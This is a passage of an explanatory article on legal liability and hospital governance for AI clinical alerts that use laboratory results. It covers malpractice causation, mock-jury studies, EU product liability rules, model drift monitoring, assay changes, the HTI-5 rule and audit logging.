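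Causation is the harder part of the man's claim. He normally has to show that stopping the ibuprofen would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose 30 in 100 such patients develop the injury if they stay on the drug and 20 in 100 if they stop (these figures are invented). Stopping would have spared 10 of the 30, so it had only about a one-in-three chance of sparing this man. Under the traditional rule he loses, however careless the physician was. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance, and there he might recover about a third of his damages. The defence would also point out, as Wilson and colleagues did, that no treatment has been proven to stop kidney injury.

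If the hospital employs the physician, it is vicariously liable for the physician's negligence. The patient could also accuse the hospital of its own negligence if, for instance, it showed the physician forty false alerts in one morning and had known for months that staff were dismissing correct alerts. This argument may also help the physician, which is one reason a hospital and its physicians sometimes need separate lawyers.

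The laboratory faces little risk of liability. It measured the creatinine correctly and reported it on time, and a value of 1.2 does not require an urgent telephone call. The risk would be greater if the laboratory had printed the forecast in its own report and then sent the report to the wrong physician.

A claim against the developer is also weak, because the software gave the right warning. The man could still challenge the screen's design, for example if physicians closed the alert with the same key they used to sign orders. American makers of drugs and devices can often rely on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a maker that adequately warns the physician has met its duty to warn the patient. Even if the claim fails, a broad indemnity clause could require the hospital to pay the developer's legal costs.

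### When a physician follows a wrong warning

Now suppose the man's true creatinine was still 0.9 and the 1.2 came from another patient's blood. The alert fires and recommends fluids. The physician gives them, but the man has a weak heart, so fluid collects in his lungs and he needs a ventilator.

Following a software recommendation is not in itself a defence, because the physician still has to meet the standard of care. However, a careful physician can normally rely on a result that the laboratory has released. If an alert recommends a large volume of fluid, and this is usual practice for a patient with those laboratory results, a physician who follows it is probably not negligent. But if the chart clearly records heart failure, giving that much fluid may be negligent whatever the alert recommended.

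The laboratory may now be the main defendant, unless a nurse put the wrong label on the tube. A 33% rise would have exceeded the limit in the release software described earlier, so a specialist would have looked at the result before releasing it. The man's lawyer would ask why that specialist did not request a new sample. The laboratory could also be liable for harm it could have prevented by reporting the mistake sooner. US laboratory regulations do not generally give patients a right to sue, but a violation can be evidence of negligence.

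If the laboratory belongs to the hospital, the hospital is liable for the laboratory's mistakes. The hospital may itself have been negligent if the laboratory corrected the creatinine result but the patient list still showed the old forecast, and the physician gave another litre of fluid based on that forecast.

The developer can argue that the model worked properly on the number it received. The man could reply that mix-ups are foreseeable and that a better design would have suggested repeating the test. His claim would be stronger if the model itself was faulty, especially if the developer knew that it overestimated risk in patients like him and did not disclose this.

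Such claims are difficult to prove. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted in Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble finding out how a product works, proposing a reasonable alternative design and showing that the AI caused the harm. He adds that the defendants may blame each other.

The software's regulatory status can also affect liability. US federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's full premarket approval, but generally not claims over devices that the FDA cleared by the more common, less demanding route. Software that is not a device has no such protection, so a developer that designs its product to stay outside device law gives up a possible defence.

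### What courts have decided

Court decisions on medical AI are scarce. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama wrongful-death case involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to physicians. Patients do not sign such agreements, but the case suggests that the wording can still affect what a developer owes them. The ruling covers one contract in one state, and a developer that markets its software as a replacement for a physician's judgment could not count on the same result.

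Other rulings have gone against software companies at an early stage. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a record vendor's ordering software had contributed to a gap in a patient's oxygen monitoring after surgery. The software involved no AI, but the dispute was about how an order screen can mislead a physician, and a similar dispute could easily arise over an AI recommendation. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and treated its app as a product for the claims about its design. Neither ruling found the company liable.

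In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, described courts as seemingly reluctant to hold developers liable. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are now concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. None of these rulings concerns a physician who followed or overrode a prediction based on laboratory results, though Hilbert's statement may be true of AI in general.

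### How mock jurors judge an override

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have turned to experiments in which members of the public read an invented malpractice case and judge the physician. The best-known concern radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

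When AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, compared with about 56% and 65% when the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the figures were about 50% and 64%, so the AI's error gave the radiologist little or no protection.

The jurors were not unreasonable, since a radiologist who receives a correct warning has a better chance to avoid the harm. But the value of a warning depends on how often such warnings are right, and most of the jurors knew only that this one was. Bernstein's team told some of them the AI's error rates. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a follow-up study, reports that this information can make radiologists seem less culpable. If 70% of a hospital's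 kidney alerts are false, a physician sued for overriding one will want the jury to know that.

The follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* on March 10, tested whether the radiologist's own conduct also matters (Penn State Health News, 2026). The 282 participants read about a patient with irreversible brain damage whose radiologist had missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's output. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

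In the second version, unlike the first, the radiologist both formed an independent opinion and looked at the scan twice, so the study cannot show which of these mattered to the jurors. More than half still found against the radiologist, and a busy department may not have time to read every scan twice. For a kidney forecast, the equivalent would be for the physician to record an estimate of the risk before seeing the score, then reconsider it afterward. This takes less time than rereading a scan, but no mock-jury study has tested it.

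Laboratory recommendations may be closer to treatment advice than to a missed finding on a scan. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany, where they included physicians because German courts rely on medical experts.

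In the study's scenario, a patient with ovarian cancer suffers harm after chemotherapy. The AI recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US public | German public | German physicians |
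|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged a physician most harshly for giving nonstandard care when the AI had recommended standard care. Americans rated the standard dose higher when the AI had recommended it (5.45) than when the physician had given it against the AI's advice (5.03). German physicians did not rate these two cases significantly differently, but they judged a nonstandard dose less harshly if the AI had recommended it.

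When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally. This finding is fairly secure for the American public but less so for the German physicians, because the analysis included only 248 of the 387 who took part and the data are compatible with a moderate preference for accepting the advice.

Tacconelli and colleagues reasonably conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage physicians from using AI. But the same results could encourage physicians to follow advice they believe is wrong. Stopping ibuprofen when creatinine is rising is standard care, so the man's physician made the kind of override that people judged most harshly. If physicians protected themselves by acting on every kidney alert with a PPV of 30%, they would treat seven patients unnecessarily for every three who might benefit. Wilson and colleagues suggest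 fear of legal consequences as one possible reason for the higher death rate among patients with alerts in non-teaching hospitals.

Real juries may react differently, because they hear experts, deliberate and have to consider causation. Most malpractice claims also never reach a verdict. Laboratory cases could be easier to defend than radiology cases, because a lawyer can show the jury a bleed on a scan but not a kidney injury in a creatinine of 1.2. But the physician would have received an alert describing the risk in plain words, which the patient's lawyer could read to the jury.

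### What would reduce physicians' uncertainty

*It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 US physicians about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The title quotes a physician describing who is responsible for a prescription. The physicians generally assumed they would answer for any harm, but they did not know how a court would treat their use of the tool.

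The physicians mainly compared the tool to the safety warnings that appear when they prescribe certain high-risk drugs. They saw clicking on one of those warnings as a record that they had reviewed the risk and accepted responsibility, but they could not tell whether opening an AI explanation would count in the same way. One physician wanted to correct the tool's advice for patients with several illnesses but worried about how a ticked feedback box would look in a lawsuit. Another would email the medical director about an error instead of reporting it in the tool, to avoid becoming responsible for finding the tool's mistakes. A hospital that relies on physicians to report bad recommendations could therefore hear about far fewer than they notice.

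The physicians wanted four kinds of information alongside a recommendation:

- guidelines from medical societies and published research, so that they could compare the advice with accepted practice;
- their own hospital's guidelines, especially where these differ from national ones;
- material that helps them explain the treatment and its risks to the patient;
- contact details for specialists who could give a second opinion and for staff who could fix the tool.

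One of the physicians had testified in a case where a colleague followed another provider's advice instead of the guidelines and was liable for the harm. The physician expected courts to treat AI advice the same way. This is sensible because outside advice does not replace the standard of care. The hospital could show its own ibuprofen policy and the phone number of the laboratory specialist on duty with the kidney alert.

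These interviews show what physicians believe about the law, and those beliefs may be wrong. The information they asked for could also be used against them. If the alert displays a guideline that advises stopping ibuprofen, a physician who continues the drug without recording a reason will be harder to defend. Displaying the guideline may still be good for patients, since it gives the physician a better chance of making the right choice.

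### Who should answer

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license American physicians. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it says that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It also says they should be able to explain why they followed a recommendation, and should document why they departed from one. Medical boards discipline physicians but do not award compensation, so the Federation's position mainly concerns accountability. Courts may still treat it as evidence of what careful physicians do.

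The strongest argument for this position is that negligence law already takes account of what the physician could reasonably have known. A physician who checks a recommendation properly and is misled by a hidden fault in the model has not been negligent and should not have to pay. If physicians had a special exemption, those who checked nothing would benefit most. The physician is also the only possible defendant who can examine the patient before the harm occurs.

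The American Medical Association (AMA) wants liability for harm to be assigned according to who can prevent it. Its framework for clinical AI, published in October 2026, gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organizations. The AMA argues that physicians cannot be expected to protect patients from harm caused by AI when they do not control much of how it is built and deployed (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

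In November, Bettelheim reports, the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its proposal, developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organization requires physicians to use a particular product, the organization or the vendor should be liable for harmful errors.

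The AMA's view is strongest when the software has a fault that no physician could find at the bedside. Bettelheim gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to check. The developer or the hospital could have made the software withhold advice when results were missing, but making the physician pay does not encourage either of them to do so. A careful physician should win in court, but being sued would still be costly and stressful.

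The association's policies are in tension. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight, so it wants physicians to keep the final decision but carry less of the liability for it. That position is easier to defend when a physician reasonably followed a wrong warning than when the physician overrode a correct one. In the second case the product did not injure anyone, so the proposed protection would presumably not apply. The phrase "as intended" would also cause disputes, because nearly every vendor intends physicians to check the output.

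According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance because the "black box" nature of many products makes flaws hard to spot. A hospital that buys a kidney model cannot inspect the training data and may not be allowed to change the model. But it chooses the alert threshold, connects the laboratory data and decides how many patients each physician looks after. Those choices can make a good model dangerous, and the developer has little control over them.

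Developers can use the same facts in their defence. They never see the patient, and they cannot know that one hospital has changed the units for creatinine or that another uses an inpatient model in its clinics. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants FDA to avoid extra monitoring duties that are not based on a product's actual risk. Greater liability could also raise prices or keep useful products off the market. These points support sharing responsibility, but they do not justify a contract that makes the hospital pay for a fault in the developer's model. An opinion piece in KevinMD (2026) argues that the companies that succeed in clinical markets will be those that offer clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification.

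Physicians disagree about who should be liable for harm involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Of these positions, the AMA's general principle gives the best incentives, but a broad exemption for physicians is a poor way to apply it. If physicians were exempt and a developer escaped liability as the one in Alabama did, an injured patient might have nobody left to sue. Legislators would need to make sure that someone else could pay before exempting physicians. A hospital can already refuse to indemnify a vendor for defects in the vendor's product, and accept responsibility for the thresholds and connections it sets up itself.

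### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue developers. Member states must apply its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive still covers products already on sale by then, so two patients with the same injury could have different rights depending on when the maker first supplied the software.

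The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several provisions deal with the difficulty of proving anything about a complex model:

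- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

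The maker can try to rebut each presumption. It can also generally defend itself by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence. Once the AI Act's design duties apply to medical devices in 2028, a maker whose kidney model does not let physicians properly interpret or override its output may also face a presumption that the model is defective.

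In the EU, a contract cannot limit what the maker owes an injured patient, so a licence that leaves final medical decisions to physicians would not defeat the patient's claim. The product's instructions and intended use still affect how safe people can expect it to be. The maker also cannot reduce the patient's compensation by showing that a physician's mistake contributed to the harm. It may be able to recover part of the money from the physician or hospital afterwards, so an indemnity clause remains important to European hospitals.

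The directive can also affect hospitals that write their own software, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. This may depend on whether the hospital uses the model in the course of a commercial activity, which is far from clear for a public hospital that treats patients free of charge.

The new rules would help the man with the kidney alert most if a design fault had made the model overestimate his risk. They would help him little if the laboratory had mixed up the tubes, and not at all if his physician had overridden a correct warning, because the product would not be defective. National law still governs claims against physicians and hospitals for careless treatment. In Romania, for example, *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that a radiologist is liable only if there is harm, fault and a clear causal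 link between them.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those claims. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The presumption would not have helped a patient whose physician ignored a correct alert, since the fault there comes after the output. The patient would still have to prove that a careful physician would have acted on the warning and that doing so would have saved his kidneys.

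## What the hospital and laboratory must check before and after launch

Models drift, which means that they lose accuracy as patients, treatments or data change. A physician can correct one wrong score, for instance by remembering that a patient with a creatinine of 1.2 has been vomiting, but cannot tell from individual cases whether the model has been scoring everyone too high for a month. Someone has to review many cases together to detect that.

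As with the sepsis alerts, one physician sees too few cases to notice a change in PPV, but the hospital as a whole sees enough. If the PPV of a kidney alert fell from 30% to 20%, a hospital with 500 alerts in three months would have about 100 correct alerts instead of about 150. Chance alone would almost never cause a drop that large.

A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

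### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Before launch, the hospital should test the model on data from its own past patients, regardless of what the vendor's studies found elsewhere. Reviewers at UC Davis Health ask, among other things, whether the model does at least as well as existing methods, is accurate enough for the risk involved, and is acceptably calibrated.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. Of 100 patients with a score of 30%, about 30 should go on to have the injury. The area under the curve does not measure calibration. A model that predicted twice each patient's true risk would still rank patients in the right order, so its area under the curve would be the same. But an alert threshold of 30% would flag patients whose true risk was 15%.

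The number of true cases limits what local validation can establish. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 inpatients had the condition. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 50 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%, and a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would contribute about five cases, too few to judge how well the system works for that group. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that a system's overall accuracy can look stable while the system performs worse for certain ethnic groups. To check small groups, a hospital will usually need several years of records or data pooled with other hospitals.

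### SmartAlert's route from silent run to launch

All twelve of Stanford's blood-test models lost accuracy in their silent run, when their output was hidden from clinicians. Before such a run starts, a hospital should write down the minimum performance it will accept, because a team that has spent a year on a model can persuade itself afterwards that almost any result is good enough.

The SmartAlert team tested the model's predictions live at Stanford Hospital before the randomized pilot, and Liang and colleagues found that the predictions reached the team's target positive predictive value. The team also had to agree with clinicians on which model errors were acceptable. They began by defining "stable" with an agreed range for each component of the blood count.

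The team then chose to let SmartAlert miss some stable counts rather than risk labeling an unstable one stable. A missed stable count leads to an extra blood test, but an unstable count labeled stable could hide a bleed. As a result, 72% of the counts that SmartAlert did not label stable in early use turned out to be stable. An engineer who tuned the tool only for accuracy might reduce these errors but make it more dangerous.

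The launch excluded intensive care and bone marrow transplant patients. From July 25, 2024, the software randomly assigned each patient to have alerts either shown or only logged. By early November, it had screened 9,537 patients, shown 213 alerts and logged another 998 without showing them, so a serious fault would have affected few people.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models*, Christopher Sharp, the health system's chief medical information officer and a co-author of the SmartAlert paper, outlines its general approach to governing AI. The central step is a pre-launch assessment of how much benefit the hospital could realistically get from a model and the work around it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, low-stakes tools such as meeting transcription skip the assessment. For the rest,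 a governance group that includes executives makes the final decision. That seems right, since approving a model also commits the hospital to paying someone to monitor it.

Duke's health system ties the amount of checking to the number of users. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a language-model tool that searches and summarizes patient records, where clinicians can save their own reusable instructions. A clinician must review the output every time a personal instruction is used. Releasing an instruction more widely requires more evidence, training and monitoring. By the end of the study, two of the 752 saved instructions had been approved for the whole health system. The scheme limits how far an untested instruction can spread, but nobody has independently validated its thresholds.

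### When the laboratory changes its assay

Suppose the laboratory replaces its creatinine assay, the method it uses to measure creatinine, and the new one reads 4% higher. The man's creatinine result of 1.2 would become 1.25, which no physician would treat differently.

The first effect appears when the software compares new results with old ones. The release software described earlier holds any creatinine that has changed by more than 17.9%. If the earlier result came from the old assay and the latest from the new one, a true rise of 14% looks like 18.6%, so more results go to the specialist. The kidney alert has a similar problem with patients whose creatinine is always high. If a patient's level goes from 3.0 to 3.2 mg/dL, the new assay reports 3.33, and the apparent rise of 0.33 exceeds the alert's limit of 0.3. These errors fade once the earlier results also come from the new assay,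 which takes about a week for the alert and 90 days for the release software.

The second effect is permanent. A model that uses the creatinine level itself will now score everyone a little higher, which has the same effect as lowering the alert threshold without the committee's knowledge. Suppose this adds 30 alerts per 1,000 inpatients, two of them correct, to the 135 in the earlier example. The PPV then falls from 30% to 25%.

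Most of the people involved would not notice the change to a new creatinine assay. The laboratory's quality control results would stay normal because staff set new target values for the new assay. The messages would stay valid because the LOINC code for creatinine used earlier does not specify a method, and the OBX field for the method is optional. Physicians would see an occasional extra alert.

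Whoever charts the model's inputs and alert rate is most likely to notice. If the hospital measures creatinine 400 times a day, with an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, a shift of 0.044 is hard to distinguish from random variation in the daily average. In a weekly average, the shift is about three times the expected random variation, or somewhat less in practice because the same patients have repeated tests. The rise from 135 to 165 alerts would become noticeable after about the same time.

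An influx of sicker patients could produce the same two changes. Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether the model's performance has worsened. In this case both tests would eventually be positive, and staff would probably find the cause faster from a dated list of laboratory changes than from either test.

It is much better to catch the problem before the switch. The laboratory normally runs the same specimens on both assays first, so it knows about the 4% difference. The informatics team can raise a month of stored creatinine values by 4%, rerun the model and count the additional alerts. The committee can then change the threshold, ask the developer to recalibrate the model, or have new values converted to the old scale before the model uses them.

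CLIA rules already require laboratories to update their clients when a change affects results or their interpretation. Regulators wrote this requirement for the people who order tests, so the hospital should add whoever runs the model to those the laboratory notifies.

### Why a working alert can look wrong

An effective alert is harder to monitor because preventing injuries lowers its measured positive predictive value. Suppose 100 flagged patients have a 30% risk of injury without treatment, and treatment prevents half of the injuries. Fifteen patients are then injured instead of 30, so the measured value is 15%, and the 15 patients whose injuries were prevented are counted as false alarms.

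If the developer retrains the model on these data, it will learn that such patients have a 15% risk. Their scores will then fall below the alert threshold, physicians will no longer treat them early, and the injuries will return. A falling PPV can therefore mean either that the model has got worse or that the alert is working, and the two cases call for opposite responses.

SmartAlert has a different version of the problem, because a skipped blood count leaves no result to check the prediction against. Clinicians who went ahead with the test despite the alert probably had more reason to worry, so checking only those results would make the model look worse than it is.

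A silent comparison group solves both problems, as long as the hospital keeps it after the trial ends, but the data accumulate slowly. If the hospital withholds one alert in ten, 500 alerts a quarter yield 50 silent ones. With that sample, an estimated PPV of 30% has a range of 17% to 43%. A year of silent alerts narrows the range to about 24% to 36%.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group for organizations that build or use medical AI, includes such a comparison in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis models. One measure divides the rate of bad outcomes among patients exposed to the model by the rate among unexposed patients.

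A hospital can easily justify withholding an alert while its benefit is unproven, as with kidney alerts. Once trials show that an alert saves lives, withholding it is hard to justify, but the hospital can still monitor the inputs and the alert rate. It can also have clinicians read a sample of charts and judge whether each warning was reasonable at the time.

### Switching it off

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) advises having a plan for safely removing a system if it starts to fail or the company behind it closes. It also suggests approvals that expire unless the system passes a new evaluation, which suits hospitals that cannot monitor the system continuously.

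The hospital should decide before launch when it would withdraw a tool. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, gives the example of Stanford's hospice screening tool, which the hospital adjusts or retires if clinicians mark too many of its suggestions "Not relevant". For the kidney alert, the value-of-information test gives a more principled limit. If treatment is worthwhile only above a 20% probability of disease, an alert with a true PPV below 20% should no longer interrupt anyone.

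Someone on duty at night must also be able to switch the model off. When the model is off, its old scores must disappear from the patient list, and physicians need to know that the warnings have stopped, because some will have come to expect them.

### Who is responsible for what

The laboratory director's duties are the best defined. Under CLIA, the director must ensure that the laboratory verifies a test's performance before reporting patients' results and maintains quality control afterwards. For a standard test, verification means checking accuracy, precision, the range of values the method can report and the normal range.

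These requirements are poorly suited to forecasts. A model that always returns the same score for the same inputs has perfect precision, even if its predictions are bad. A laboratory that prints a risk score in its report therefore needs to add sensitivity, PPV and calibration to the usual checks.

ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires a laboratory to verify its information systems before use and to authorize, document and validate changes to them. If software releases results automatically, the laboratory must be able to suspend automatic release quickly. The standard is voluntary in the United States. In the EU, a hospital that relies on the exemption for in-house diagnostic devices generally needs a laboratory that complies with the standard or with equivalent national rules.

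The College of American Pathologists, which inspects laboratories against its own checklists, has long required them to recheck calculated results every two years and after any system change that could affect the calculation. That is a sensible minimum for an AI score, but the College revises its checklists regularly, so a laboratory should look in the current edition for items that address AI by name.

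Outside the laboratory, responsibilities depend more on contracts and hospital policy. A reasonable division would be:

| Who | What they should check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director | Assay changes, corrected results, any score in the laboratory's own report | What appears on the physician's screen |
| Hospital's AI committee | Local validation, thresholds, alert rates, results by patient group, withdrawal | Laboratory changes that nobody reports to it |
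| EHR vendor | Whether data and scores arrive intact, and whether software updates change them | Whether the prediction was right |
| Developer | Known faults, new model versions, recalibration | Almost everything local, unless the hospital sends data |

If the software is a medical device, US hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused or contributed to. They must report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

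In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with CHAI on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary, so it is more useful for planning a committee's work than for forcing a hospital to act.

The federal nondiscrimination rule (45 CFR 92.210) prohibits hospitals that receive federal health funding from discriminating on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of decision support tools. Since May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

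Laboratories know this problem well from formulas for kidney filtration. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, which could delay referral to a specialist. The current formula omits race but still uses age and sex. The rule does not forbid this, but a hospital has to know that the formula uses them and consider how they affect the estimate.

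### HTI-5 and the end of the federal "model card"

A hospital cannot look for those inputs if the vendor does not disclose them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) linked the agency's transparency rules to the nondiscrimination rule and encouraged clinicians to tell their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!", but ONC abolished the disclosure requirement two years later.

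Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about a predictive tool, called source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use, uses outside its scope, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic data. Vendors had to provide a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The duty fell on vendors, so it never covered a model that a hospital built for itself.

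ONC released HTI-5, the rule that ends this requirement, on October 26, 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that it also removes vendors' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep the information current. By its text, the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which was scheduled for October 28, though a few amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives December 28 as the date for the source attributes. This fits ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, which tied the decision support change to the rule's main effective date. Vendors must still give hospitals the information until then, so a hospital that wants a copy should save one now.

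According to Nonalgorithmic, the government gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety falls under the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement does not single out this one.

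A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who need the information before a tool goes live. This answers the first reason well, because a committee choosing between two kidney models would read about training data even if a ward physician on a night shift would not.

The appeal to FDA is also weak, because much decision support software is outside device law and FDA only recommends what the makers of such software should disclose. The nondiscrimination rule regulates the hospital and does not require the vendor to disclose anything. The timing is also awkward, because in June Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector had asked the same department for more help evaluating and governing AI.

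The cost argument is harder to dismiss, since writing 31 descriptions for every tool takes work and nobody has shown that they prevented harm. But hospitals still need the facts, and each will now have to ask for them separately. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a term of the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital could also ask for:

- notice before each update, with time to run the new version silently;
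- performance at the alert threshold the hospital will use;
- help with recalibration after an assay change;
- access to the complete logs, including after the contract ends.

A large health system can probably get these terms. A small hospital has far less bargaining power, although the federal rule gave it the same information. Small hospitals may do better by negotiating through a purchasing group.

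### What the log must hold

When a patient is harmed, investigators need to reconstruct what the physician could have known at the time. The current record is a poor guide, because results get corrected and models change. For the man with the kidney forecast, an adequate log might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and alert threshold | Version 3, alert at 30% |
| Inputs, with units, times and anything missing | Creatinine 0.9 and 1.2 mg/dL, no urine output recorded |
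| Output | 30%, calculated at 06:16 |
| What the software displayed | The exact wording, and whether it was a pop-up or a column |
| To whom and when | Resident on duty, 07:10 |
| Response | Dismissed with a reason, ibuprofen continued |
| Later changes | Creatinine corrected at 09:00, physician told at 09:20 |

The log should store the input values themselves, because after nine o'clock a link to the creatinine result would lead to the corrected value. The hospital also has to record scores that triggered no alert, or it could not find the patient whose 28% fell just short of the threshold. All the systems need synchronized clocks, since a discrepancy of a few minutes can make it unclear whether a warning came before or after an order. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) adds errors and system states to the list, so that failed calculations are recorded too.

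Duke's tool logs every use with its response, sources and any feedback, so staff can identify the users a defect may have affected. A hospital also needs to be able to identify affected patients. If it discovers in March that the model misread creatinine throughout February, it should be able to list everyone who received a wrong score and check on them.

CLIA requires laboratories to keep most test records for at least two years. Malpractice claims can come later, so it makes sense to keep the AI log for as long as the medical record.

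Logs also show what human review changes. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot, unrelated to laboratories, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. If the program had recorded only the final decisions, nobody would know that reviewers had reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals.

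A hospital can test its log during the silent run. Someone outside the project picks a few patients at random and tries to work out, from the log alone, what the physician would have seen and when.
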